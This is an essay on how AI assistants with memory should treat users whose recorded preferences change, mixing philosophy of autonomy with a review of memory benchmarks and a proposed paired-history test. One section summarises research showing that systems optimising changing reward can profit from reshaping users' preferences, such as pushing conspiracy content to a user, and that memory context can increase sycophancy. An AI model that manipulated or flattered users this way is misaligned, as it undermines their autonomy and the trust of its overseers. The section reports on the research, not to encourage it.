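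Commitments also involve other people. If Mara promised her partner a year without meat and the assistant deletes the promise as a mistake, it loses track of a commitment she may still have to keep. If she never made the promise and the assistant records that she changed her mind, it wrongly implies that she broke her word. I expect most people would find the second error harder to forgive. When the assistant can't tell which happened, it can avoid both errors by leaving the question open.

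### Whose preferences count after a change

The simplest view is that only Mara's present preferences count. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives two good reasons for ignoring many past desires. One is that some desires are meant to apply only while they last. A person who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if they still feel like it then. Most tastes are probably like that. When Mara asked for lentils every Friday, she presumably meant for as long as she liked them.

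Other desires depend on a value judgement. If Mara avoided meat because she thought killing animals was wrong, and she no longer thinks so, acting on the old desire would mean following a judgement she now rejects. Parfit allows an exception for people who see their own change of mind as a corruption.

That leaves desires that were unconditional and faded without any change of judgement. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted it whether or not he would go on wanting it. He later lost the desire without thinking any less of poetry. If such desires still count, he has a strong reason to write poems he has no wish to write. He expects most of us to find that conclusion hard to believe.

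But if Mara can disregard a desire just because she had it in March, it is less clear why she should care now about what she will want next March. Parfit raises this objection to the theory that each of us should do what is best for our own life as a whole. That theory requires future desires to count as much as present ones, and its defenders can't easily explain why past ones shouldn't.

Pettigrew (2018) argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that a person's past values may count in their present decisions. One of his characters, Blandine, spent years preparing to be a musician, practising instead of seeing her friends and studying hard so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago her values suddenly changed, and now she wants to study particle physics. She owes her university place to the work of earlier selves who would have been distraught at what she plans to do with it.

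Pettigrew compares Blandine with Roshni, whose grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and has since died. It seems reasonable for Roshni to give some weight to her grandmother's wish that she go to university, and Pettigrew suggests the same may hold for Blandine and the wishes of her past selves. He defends a *Beneficiary Principle*, according to which people who have justly benefited from certain sacrifices by their past selves are obliged to give those selves' preferences some weight.

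One difference is that Roshni's grandmother never gave up her values, while Blandine did. Pettigrew replies that a person is like a group made up of her selves at different times, and that each past self kept its values until it ceased to exist. Readers who think Blandine is one person who changed her mind will find the comparison weaker.

In Pettigrew's theory, a person combines her selves' values in a weighted average. When the outcome of each option is certain, the score of an option a is

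V(a) = w₁ × U₁(a) + w₂ × U₂(a) + w₃ × U₃(a)

where U₁, U₂ and U₃ are the values that her past, present and future selves give the option, and the weights w add up to 1. He finds few strict rules for the weights. He does suggest giving more weight to selves with whom she has a close connection, for example because they share her values or made sacrifices for her.

*Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist, 2006) considers choices that will change what a person prefers. For example, someone may know that they will wish they were single if they marry and wish they were married if they don't. Bykvist argues that what you should do doesn't depend on how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it. On this view, an assistant shouldn't tell Mara that she would be appalled at her dinner if she had stayed vegetarian.

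These are mostly theories about what is best for Mara or how she should choose, and they don't give an assistant the authority to choose for her. Parfit notes that it may be wrong to override someone's present desires for their own good, because this infringes their autonomy.

### Holding Mara to a savings plan

Sometimes, though, a user asks an assistant to resist her later wishes. Suppose Mara writes in March, "Move £300 a month into savings for a year, and don't let me talk you out of it." By September she has saved £1,800, and she writes, "Stop the payments."

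Imagine that she could score her options from 0 to 10 on a common scale, from the point of view of her March self, her September self, and the self who will want a deposit for a flat next spring:

| Option | March self | September self | Next spring's self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep saving £300 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Save £150 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Stop | 0 | 9 | 3 |

If only the present counts, she should stop saving. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for the three selves, saving £150 scores highest, with 6.3 points against 5.4 for each of the other options. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, she should keep saving £300, which scores 6.6 against 6.5 for saving £150 and 4.2 for stopping. An assistant that chose the weights would in effect be choosing what she does with her money. She could use the same calculations to think the decision over for herself.

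Her March instruction might still have authority of a different kind. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), Dworkin asks why we respect people's decisions even when we think them unwise. According to the *evidentiary view*, we do so because people generally know their own interests best, so a past decision about a situation the person had never been in has little force. According to the *integrity view*, which Dworkin prefers, autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own values, even if they sometimes act from weakness or caprice. Someone who wants control over their whole life will also want a say in what happens if they lose the capacity to decide. Dworkin calls this *precedent autonomy*.

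Dworkin's main example is a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If he is competent when he begs, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give him the blood, even if they are confident that he'll be appalled tomorrow. His plea is a new exercise of autonomy, and it cancels the old one. But suppose an accident has deranged him, and he will recover his reason if he lives. Giving him the blood would then violate his autonomy, because he never changed his mind while he was competent.

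On this account, the assistant should stop Mara's payments. She is as competent in September as she was in March, and on Dworkin's argument, a competent person's new decision takes priority even when it comes from weakness of will. The assistant can remind her once of what she wrote in March, since she asked for some resistance. If she repeats her request, it should comply.

Even if the assistant suspects that the user is only tempted, it shouldn't make an exception. Pettigrew distinguishes a real change of values from temptation, in which people keep their values but something else drives their actions. An atheist who has always valued facing death without religion may only be tempted if he wants a priest in his last terrified minutes. But if he converted after several days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, and then asks for a priest after a car crash, his values have changed. The instruction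 "stop the payments" would look the same in either case.

If Mara wants to bind herself more firmly, she can open a fixed-term savings account. Another of Pettigrew's characters can similarly make an irreversible agreement with his pension scheme to give part of his pension to charity. An assistant that refuses Mara's instructions has to judge what she really wants, which a bank holding her to its terms doesn't have to do.

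Precedent autonomy matters more if a user loses the capacity to decide. Someone with bipolar disorder might, while well, ask an assistant to block large transfers during a manic episode. Dworkin's argument supports honouring that request, but somebody has to judge whether an episode has begun, and an assistant can't do that reliably from a few messages. It would be better for the assistant to contact a person the user has named in advance.

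The instruction must also be explicit. Dworkin requires an actual past decision made with the present circumstances in mind, not just a choice that would fit the person's character. So the record "Mara is careful with money" gives an assistant no authority to block a transfer, even if it describes her accurately. An ordinary record is only evidence of what she wants, and what she says now can outweigh it.

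Critics doubt that earlier decisions should have so much power after a person loses capacity. Dresser argues in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), Dresser adds that people often overestimate how much illness and injury would reduce their well-being. The patient may also have forgotten the values behind the directive and now care about other things.

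The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a position between the two. Agnieszka Jaworska emphasizes whether a person can still value things, even if they need help to act on those values. Someone with moderate Alzheimer's disease may no longer care about independence but still care deeply about family, and Jaworska argues that this present value has authority. *Advance decisions in dementia* also defends some right to present autonomy, based on the "sense of liberty" it gives. Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, goes further and rejects three ways of using past desires to determine what is good for such patients now.

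Dresser's point about prediction applies to Mara too. By September she knows what it is like to live on £300 less each month, which she could only predict in March. That is another reason to believe her, and it doesn't depend on Dworkin's theory of autonomy.

### When a change is the user's own

People don't always change their preferences freely. Mara might have started eating meat because she thought about it and changed her mind, because her new partner mocked her, or because her assistant kept showing her pictures of steak. Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether a preference is a person's own, and each would require an assistant to know something different about her.

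Harry Frankfurt's 1971 test concerns what people want to want. Two people may both crave a drug, but one wishes the craving had no power over them while the other is content with it. Frankfurt thinks only the contented person acts on a desire they have made their own. To apply his test, an assistant would have to know whether Mara minds wanting lamb. Users sometimes reveal this, for example by writing "I wish I didn't enjoy meat so much". But Frankfurt's test doesn't depend on how a desire arose, so Mara's could pass even if someone had skilfully manipulated both her appetite and her attitude to it.

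John Christman's test, first published in 1991, is about that history. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if they didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have resisted had they paid attention to it. They must also be able to reflect on this without self-deception or anything else that interferes with their thinking. If Mara learned how the pictures of steak had influenced her and didn't mind, the preference would be hers, but not if she felt that someone had tampered with her. An assistant could at least keep a history of what it had shown her, though it wouldn't know about influences elsewhere, such as what her partner had said at dinner.

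Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) concerns people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls the result an *adaptive preference*. He contrasts it with deliberately learning to be content with what is possible, which he thinks a free person may do. To tell whether Mara's preference is adaptive, an assistant would need to know which options she had when it formed, and whether she would change back if the missing ones became available. If she became a vegetarian when she couldn't afford meat, what she eats after a pay rise might show this. Donald Bruckner has since argued that many adaptive preferences are rational if the person endorses them on reflection, so an assistant that correctly identified one would still have to decide whether to respect it.

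Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully understand. A student may take a music course because she suspects classical music has something she can't hear yet. At first she may need other reasons to attend, such as a good grade, and she can't fully explain what she is after until she has learned to hear it. If Mara is trying to become someone who cares about animals, her lapses don't show that she has given up, and a record of what she usually orders won't show that aim. The assistant would have to know what she is trying to become, and she might describe it badly.

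Frankfurt's and Christman's tests can give different results for the same preference. Suppose Mara wants lamb and is happy to want it, but would be furious to learn that an advertiser had paid the assistant to cultivate the taste. She passes Frankfurt's test because she endorses her desire, but fails Christman's because she would object to how she acquired it.

One could object that an assistant treats Mara like a patient if it investigates whether her new preference is authentic before ordering her dinner. We don't do this to a friend who has started eating meat, and most of our preferences come from parents, adverts and people we happened to meet. The objection seems right about whether the assistant should obey her. Dworkin's integrity view leaves competent people free to act on weakness and whim, so they keep the right to choose even when a preference has a dubious origin. The assistant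 should check that the request really comes from Mara, and then carry it out.

The origin of a change in Mara's preferences can matter without limiting what she may do. She may want help thinking about it. More importantly, the company behind the assistant should examine its own influence on her, much as a doctor should avoid gifts from drug companies whether or not a patient likes the prescription. Judging the company's conduct doesn't require anyone to decide which of her desires are authentic.

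### Changes that the assistant causes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why good intentions may not be enough. Developers often train a system to maximize reward, a score for how well it did. The usual mathematics assumes that the person's way of scoring stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it vary with the person's *cognitive state* θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. Each action can change the world, the person's θ, or both. The same action may be good according to one θ and bad according to another, and the model doesn't specify which θ should count.

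In Carroll and colleagues' example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob would hate this now, so he gives the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who gives each later one +100. If the system maximizes the total of the scores Bob gives at each step, its best policy is to show him conspiracy theories whenever there are at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have a similar objective. They also prove a general result for a simple case in which a person can change from one way of scoring to another but can't change back. If the person would give higher average scores after the change than any policy could earn without it, then the best policy over a long enough period is to change the person.

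Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences creates the opposite problem, called *lock-in*. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy by that standard is to keep him one, and to draw him back if he drifts away by chance. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because by then he may sincerely ask for more of the same.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either allows bad influence or leaves the system with too little it may do:

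| Objective | Whose scores count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | The system may do anything that wins approval in the end |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Lock-in, or misery for someone who has since changed |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each moment without the system | It gives up on helping people improve, and harmful influence remains possible |
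| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often the system can do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring the future | It misses delayed harm, as with clickbait that later costs users' trust |
| Privileged reward | Those of a version of the person that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which version is correct |
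| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could become; none may prefer that the system did nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

Several current methods resemble objectives near the top of the table. Carroll and colleagues liken final reward to the common practice of asking people which of two finished replies they prefer, which can teach a model to flatter them. Their examples are deliberately simple, so they show that these failures can happen, but not how often. Their framework also can't directly represent a person's wish about which preferences to acquire, which is what Frankfurt and Callard care about.

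An assistant can lock in a preference without any such training, just by using its memory to decide what to offer. Suppose Mara now likes meat and vegetarian food equally, but because of the March record, only 2 of the next 20 menus her assistant suggests include meat. She chooses meat once. If the memory records only what she ate, it will show that she eats vegetarian food 95% of the time. Recording her options as well would show that she chose meat half the times it was offered. If her options stay this narrow for long enough, she may lose interest in meat, as Elster's fox stops wanting the grapes he can't reach.

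The assistant can reduce this risk by storing the options the user chose from along with the choice, and by sometimes offering something the record would exclude. It should also tell the user when a record has narrowed a list. But a recovering alcoholic who asked never to see wine suggestions has chosen that filter, and the assistant should leave it in place until asked to change it.

Two studies from 2025, taken together, suggest that assistants with memory could entrench opinions as well as diets. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models with two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. This context made most of the models more likely to agree with the user, and a condensed profile of the user had the largest effect. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues,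 2025) found that brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's political views more extreme and more certain. Neither study followed people through months of use.

Evidence is mixed on whether personal information helps a model change someone's mind. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When the model had basic facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the debates that weren't tied. But in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested nearly 77,000 people and found that personalization added little compared with how developers had trained and prompted the model. Both studies tested deliberate persuasion, so they don't measure what happens when an assistant just keeps agreeing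 with the user.

### What the assistant owes the user

Users need to be able to inspect what the assistant remembers about them and how it uses those records. Christman's test alone would justify this, because Mara can't endorse or reject an influence she can't see. A list of records isn't enough if she can't also find out that the assistant has been removing lamb from her menus because of the record "vegetarian".

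Correcting a record should be easy. If one casual request in March was enough to create a record, one sentence in September should be enough to stop it from shaping what the user sees. If correcting a record takes more effort than creating it, both mistaken and outgrown preferences tend to last.

Mara also shouldn't have to give reasons. The assistant may ask whether her preference changed or the record was wrong, because the answer affects what it should repair, but it should act on her present wish whether or not she replies. If Pettigrew is right, Mara may owe something to her past selves, but she doesn't owe it to the assistant, which has no standing to enforce the obligation.

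The most disputed duty is to leave people free of their recorded past. On a present-only view, the assistant should never mention Mara's vegetarianism again unless she asks or a repair requires it. Pettigrew could reply that forgetting the sacrifices of past selves makes it too easy to ignore them, and Callard's aspirant may want reminders of what she is trying to become. Dworkin gives another reason to keep some old decisions, which is that they may be the only guide to what a person wanted if that person later loses the capacity to decide. Dresser would give those decisions less weight.

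A reasonable default is for the assistant not to bring up a user's past in ordinary conversation unless the user has asked for reminders, preferably with an end date. The assistant shouldn't mention the lentils each time Mara orders lamb. Nor should it add a religion's holidays every year to the calendar of someone who has left that religion, just because its memory shows they once enjoyed observing them.

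## Testing whether an assistant tells the two apart

A developer can test an assistant's memory with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Researchers published many memory benchmarks in 2025 and 2026, and several simulate users whose preferences change. None of the benchmarks below requires an assistant to say that an earlier record about the user was never true. On most of them, a system that always answers with the current value gets full marks, even if it records every mistake as a change of preference.

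### Tests in which every difference is a change

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates six months of conversation for each of 360 users. Sometimes a life event changes a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. For example, one user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, then prefers direct frameworks. The model later has to pick which of five replies suits the user now. If the user's preference has changed, one of the wrong replies suits the old preference.

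The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. If models spread their mistakes evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% of the mistakes would fall on the outdated one. The actual average was 29.2%, and all 25 models were above 25%. (Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history, which is why some models scored below the 20% expected from guessing.)

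Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, correctly answered 28.5% and 63.5% of a sample of 200 HorizonBench questions when given the full history. They did no better when given only the relevant conversations, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. This suggests the models struggle to infer a change even when given the evidence for it. HorizonBench is therefore a hard test of noticing change, but the correct reply is always the one that fits the current preference.

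Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios for *STALE*. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg, and the model answers three questions. One asks directly whether the user still cycles, one assumes it ("Since the user rides a bike every day..."), and one asks for a commuting plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the existing models, with 55.2% overall. When the old and new statements concerned the same attribute, it got 92% of the direct questions right, but only 30% of those that assumed the old fact still held.

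STALE excludes any scenario in which the user explicitly negates or corrects the old belief, so "I was never vegetarian" couldn't appear in it. Chao and colleagues also built a prototype memory that labels an old belief as kept, stale, replaced or unknown, and it raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. "Unknown" means that the current value is unclear, and none of the four labels means that the old value was false from the start.

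*DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) goes further by scoring *retention* and *update* separately. The benchmark contains 15 months of generated activity in 16 apps for ten simulated users. At five dates, three months apart, each memory system had to describe the user's current attributes, habits and preferences. Retention is the score on facts that have stayed true since the first date, and update is the score on facts that have just changed.

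No system did best at both retaining habits and tracking newly changed preferences. A-MEM retained habits best, because each new occurrence adds a note that confirms the old ones, but its score on newly changed preferences fell from 89% at the second date to 39% at the last. SimpleMem, which repeatedly merges related memories, fell from 89% to 47%. Two systems that only append new entries declined less. HippoRAG2, which stores facts as separate linked items, fell from 88% to 63%, and a plain search over the raw logs fell from 85% to 59%. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to merging, which they say blurs the boundary between the old value and the new one, while an appended entry leaves both intact. The advantage of appending is clearest in the longest histories. Averaged over all four dates, the plain search and the merging systems scored between 56% and 59%, while HippoRAG2 scored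 68%.

Each DynamicMem question is about the date on which the system answers it. For Mara, the equivalent as-of query is for her preference on 20 June as known on 20 June, and the answer is the same whether she had changed her preference or the earlier record was wrong. Other tests also assume that preferences change. *EvoArena* (2026) gives simulated users chains of one to five preference updates, and all the reversals in the test that Zhong and colleagues built for PreCoMem are real changes.

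### When old and new values compete

An assistant that keeps old records for later repairs risks answering from them. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured this risk with 74 questions from an existing benchmark. For each question, they first gave two models four numbered statements, one with the latest answer and three unrelated, then replaced one unrelated statement with an outdated answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and in all 50 new mistakes the model gave the outdated answer. Both models are small. Many of the outdated answers also match common knowledge, so their age alone may not explain the effect.

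Under the benchmark's instructions, a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower one, so the newest value is correct by definition. One item first lists Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and later lists Thomas Kyd. The author of a finished play doesn't change, so outside the benchmark the second statement could only be a correction, and a false one, but the benchmark scores it like any other update.

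In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of competition in full memory systems. One of their five tasks tests whether an assistant follows the user's current preference after an update. With Qwen3-8B as the model, Mem0 was right 53.1% of the time when it retrieved only the new preference and 26.4% when it retrieved both the old and the new. The difference in Spencer's comparison (72 versus 79 correct answers) was in the same direction.

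The other tasks mostly test whether the assistant defers too much to what it remembers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% of a set of factual questions correctly without memory, but only 56% to 63% with the various memory systems. Asking "Are you sure?" also lowered average accuracy, by 10 to 28 points. Some of the memories in these tasks record false beliefs, such as a user's belief that the Great Wall is visible from space, but they may still be accurate records of what the user believes.

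If old values do harm on their own, an assistant can store the change itself. *TRANSMEM* (2026) describes a system that saves the old preference, the new one, the type of change, the reason for it and the date from which the new one applies. On PersonaMem, a benchmark of long user histories, its best overall score was 69.3%, against 64.4% for the runner-up, A-MEM. But on questions about how a preference had evolved, it scored 62% in that comparison and Mem0 scored 65%. The current value alone isn't enough to answer PersonaMem's questions about the past, but these are about how or why a preference changed, so they presuppose that it did. A TRANSMEM entry also presupposes a change. If Mara was never vegetarian, there is no old preference to put in the first field, and the system, like HabitusMem, has no label for a record that was never true.

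### Tests that include false records

A few benchmarks include mistakes of this kind but have no questions about them. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) plants a wrong answer in an assistant's memory and corrects it later. In one case, the memory says that a woman called Caroline helped children through poetry and creative writing, when she had in fact joined a mentoring programme and spoken at a school. The only question afterwards is what the current answer is, and a note in the test labels the wrong answer "superseded". *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) puts updates and corrections into a single category, "changing facts", where the final value is the correct answer.

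MemTransit, a benchmark of 5,422 examples in *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026), comes closest to testing this distinction. For each incoming statement, a model must choose whether to append it, revise an existing record, ignore it, reject it or defer the decision. "Defer" is much like leaving a case unresolved, which few other tests reward. But "reject" applies to a new statement that the evidence contradicts, while a user's explicit correction of an old record counts as "revise". The reference answers also put historical and rejected content in the same group, so that group could include both a diet that Mara gave up and one she never had.

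*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) simulates 2,400 users over 10 to 50 sessions each, and some of these users contradict what they said before. An assistant gets full credit if it acknowledges the contradiction and tries to reconcile the two positions, whichever one it decides was real. BeliefShift does distinguish changes caused by new evidence from changes caused by pressure from the assistant. With access to earlier sessions, GPT-4o was best at tracking changes based on evidence (0.83 out of 1), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at not drifting without evidence (0.81). The drift score needs some caution because its published formula multiplies the assistant's movement by the user's true movement, so every assistant gets a perfect score when the user's view doesn't change.

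*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is an exception to the rule that the newest signal overrides earlier ones. The researchers built 200 users from more than a million real social media events, pooling the histories of about ten people for each group of users to protect their privacy. A single contradictory event counts as noise, and an interest tied to a trip or a purchase expires when the occasion is over. An assistant loses marks for personalizing with outdated information, so it has to recognize when a preference has lapsed. However, the researchers removed preferences that too few events supported before the test began. Those were the same kind of false inference that produced Mara's record, and the remaining tasks concern what the user wants now.

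Tests of corrections exist outside personal memory. *TGMS* (2026) presents a bitemporal database with separate operations for retracting and correcting an entry, and measures how well language models answer questions after a correction. Its data are communication networks, so the test doesn't involve working out whether a person has changed.

Two memory systems can score the same on a benchmark that rarely tests the skill that separates them. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) compared a memory that weighs evidence by probability with one that keeps the last thing written. They tied on three conversations from LoCoMo, because those conversations rarely contain contradictory statements from unreliable sources. The memory that weighs evidence did much better on a test with many contradictions and a signal of how reliable each statement was.

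### Paired histories

A test of whether an assistant can tell a change from an error needs cases where the difference matters. The simplest way to create them is to write two histories that differ in only one remark. Both contain the March record "Mara is vegetarian" and the meatless menu for 20 June, and in both Mara writes on 15 September, "Order me the lamb. I eat meat."

On 21 June, when she asks about a blood test, she says in one history, "I haven't eaten meat since January," and in the other, "I've eaten meat every week since January." The first remark means the March record was correct, so she must have changed after 21 June, while the second means the record was wrong. The tester loads the same record into both memories so that what a system extracted in March can't affect the result, and keeps the June conversation available to the system.

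The assistant then answers three questions about each history:

| Question | If she changed | If the record was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What does Mara prefer now? | Meat | Meat |
| What did she prefer on 20 June? | Vegetarian food | Meat |
| Which earlier conclusions must go? | The standing grocery order without meat | The grocery order, and the June menu as a guide to her tastes |

A system that trusts the newest statement answers the first question correctly in both histories. Its answer to the second depends on what it does with the old record:

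| What the system does on 15 September | 20 June, if she changed | 20 June, if the record was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites "vegetarian" with "eats meat" | Wrong | Right |
| Ends "vegetarian" that day and starts "eats meat" | Right | Wrong |

Refining the rule would not help, because the old record and the September message are the same in both histories. Any system that uses only those two will give the same answer about June in both, so it will get at least one wrong. The test should therefore count a pair as passed only if the system gets both histories right. A system that always answers "change" then gets half of the histories right but passes none of the pairs, and one that flips a coin for each history passes a quarter of the pairs on average.

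Other pairs can differ only in the source of the record. Suppose the record "Mara is vegetarian" came from a caterer's form listing Mara and her sister Ana for the June party. In one version, the form says that Mara is vegetarian and Ana eats meat, which matches the record. In the other, the names are swapped, so the assistant misread the form.

These pairs are worth running twice, with the source available and without it. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) made a similar comparison using calculated totals. When the memory kept its source, two models accepted true corrections in at least 99% of trials and accepted no false ones in 24 trials each. When they had only a summary without the source, they never reached the true total. If an assistant passes Mara's pairs only when it has the form, the fault lies in what the memory keeps.

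Each pair should also have a third version without the remark that tells the two cases apart. The right response to that version is "unresolved", or a question to Mara if the test lets the assistant ask. Otherwise an assistant that never answers "unresolved" could still do well.

A model might pass a test like this by using a shortcut. If every error involved a sister, it could learn to answer "error" whenever the word appeared, so some histories should mention a sister even though the record is right. The developer can also run a few simple rules on the finished test, such as "always change" or "always believe the newest statement", and rewrite the cases if any rule does well. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) defines its failure categories by working out what rules like these would answer.

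For the third question, the test needs a list of conclusions with known origins. Xu and colleagues check all 48 items that a memory derives about each simulated person, which catches damage that a few spot checks would miss. Mara's list should include something that must remain in both histories, such as "likes vegetable cookery" when she has asked for aubergine recipes for herself. An assistant that deletes everything would then score lower. So would a system like TRACE if it dropped the grocery order as no longer applicable and never re-evaluated June.

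### Scoring 100 cases

An assistant's verdicts can be summarized in a small table. Suppose a developer tests 100 contradicted records, of which 75 were wrong from the start and 25 were right until the user changed. That is roughly the three-to-one ratio estimated earlier for records like Mara's. The penalties for deleting good conclusions, keeping bad ones and setting conclusions aside are also the same as before.

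| True case | Verdict "error" | Verdict "change" | Verdict "unresolved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 record errors | 54 cases, 0 minutes each | 4 cases, 10 minutes each | 17 cases, 1 minute each |
| 25 preference changes | 2 cases, 6 minutes each | 16 cases, 0 minutes each | 7 cases, 1 minute each |

This assistant is right in 70 cases. A program that answers "error" every time, without reading anything, is right in 75, because three quarters of the cases are errors. The program therefore has higher overall accuracy, even though it misjudges every user whose preference has changed.

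The two kinds of mistake need separate rates. The assistant mislabels 4 of the 75 errors as changes (5%) and 2 of the 25 changes as errors (8%). The program's rates are 0% and 100%. Averaging the share of correct verdicts on errors with the share on changes also removes the advantage of the common case. The assistant judges 72% of the errors and 64% of the changes correctly, for an average of 68%, while the program averages 50%.

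Counting the minutes lost to each mistake shows how much it matters. The assistant loses 40 minutes by treating errors as changes, 12 by treating changes as errors and 24 on unresolved cases, for a total of 76. The program loses 150 minutes, and a system that treats every contradiction as a change, as several current memory systems do, loses 750.

An assistant that always answers "unresolved" would lose only 100 minutes, less than the program, without ever being right. This assumes that setting conclusions aside loses just one minute each time. If it loses two, that assistant loses 200 minutes and the one in the table loses 100. A developer should therefore report how often a system leaves a case open even though the history settles it, and test several sets of assumed losses. For example, when the record concerns a value or a commitment, mistaking a real change for an error may do far more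 harm than losing six minutes.

### Simulated users and real ones

Calculating any of these scores requires knowing what Mara preferred in March. With a simulated user, the designer decides that preference. Li and colleagues use software that first generates a sequence of preferences and then writes conversations to match, so they know the current preference and the event behind each change for every question.

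Even when the correct answer is known, readers may not be able to work it out from the conversation. Li and colleagues gave 60 items to three annotators, who saw the old preference, the user's side of the conversation about the life event and five possible values. A majority picked the intended value for 86.7% of the items, and all three did for 70.0%. When readers disagree with the answer key, a model's "mistake" may be a reasonable reading. Readers should check the paired test in the same way, and histories they can't agree on should be dropped or moved to the "unresolved" group.

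Simulated users also have more clear-cut preferences than real people. In HorizonBench, a preference stays constant until an event changes it to a clearly different value. A real person may gradually go back to eating meat over a summer, or may have had no settled preference in March. An assistant that does very well with simulated users could therefore be far too confident about real people whose past preferences were less definite.

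HorizonBench comes with a dataset that can help with this testing. Over 13 weeks, 160 people rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale in seven surveys. They also named a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated the same six again in the next survey. In 470 cases, the experience had happened or was under way and all the ratings were complete. In 17.5% of these cases, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points.

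Some of those moves may be noise, since people can answer 2 one week and 5 another without their preferences having changed. To find out how many, researchers can check how often ratings moved that far when the plan fell through, because those participants also rated the six preferences again. They can also use Heise's method of separating unreliable answers from real change, for which seven surveys are more than enough.

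The dataset doesn't include an assistant, so it contains no stored records that could be false. A study of real users would have to add one and ask people about their preferences and facts while they are current. For example, researchers could question volunteers about a fixed list of preferences and facts every two weeks, and on the same day save a copy of what each volunteer's assistant had stored. A record that disagreed with the volunteer's answer the first time the two were compared would probably be an error, while one that agreed at first and disagreed later would probably mean that the preference or fact had changed. When a volunteer contradicted a record in conversation, the researchers could check whether the assistant correctly treated it as a change or an error by looking at the volunteer's answers from around the time the record was stored and the time it was contradicted.

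Volunteers shouldn't see the stored records before they answer, since a false record could sway them. The last question should be whether their preferences changed, and their answer should be treated as one more piece of evidence because it relies on memory. Asking some questions twice within a few days, in different words, would show which preferences are too unsettled to classify as either a change or an earlier mistake. Repeated questions could create preferences, so a second group should answer only at the start and the end.

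Such a study would have to be large. If an assistant misjudges 2 of 25 real changes, the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate runs from about 2% to 25%. The 160 people in Li and colleagues' study had about 82 events that, by the three-point measure, changed their preferences. If each event had led to one contradicted record and the assistant had misjudged 7 of them, the interval would still run from about 4% to 17%.
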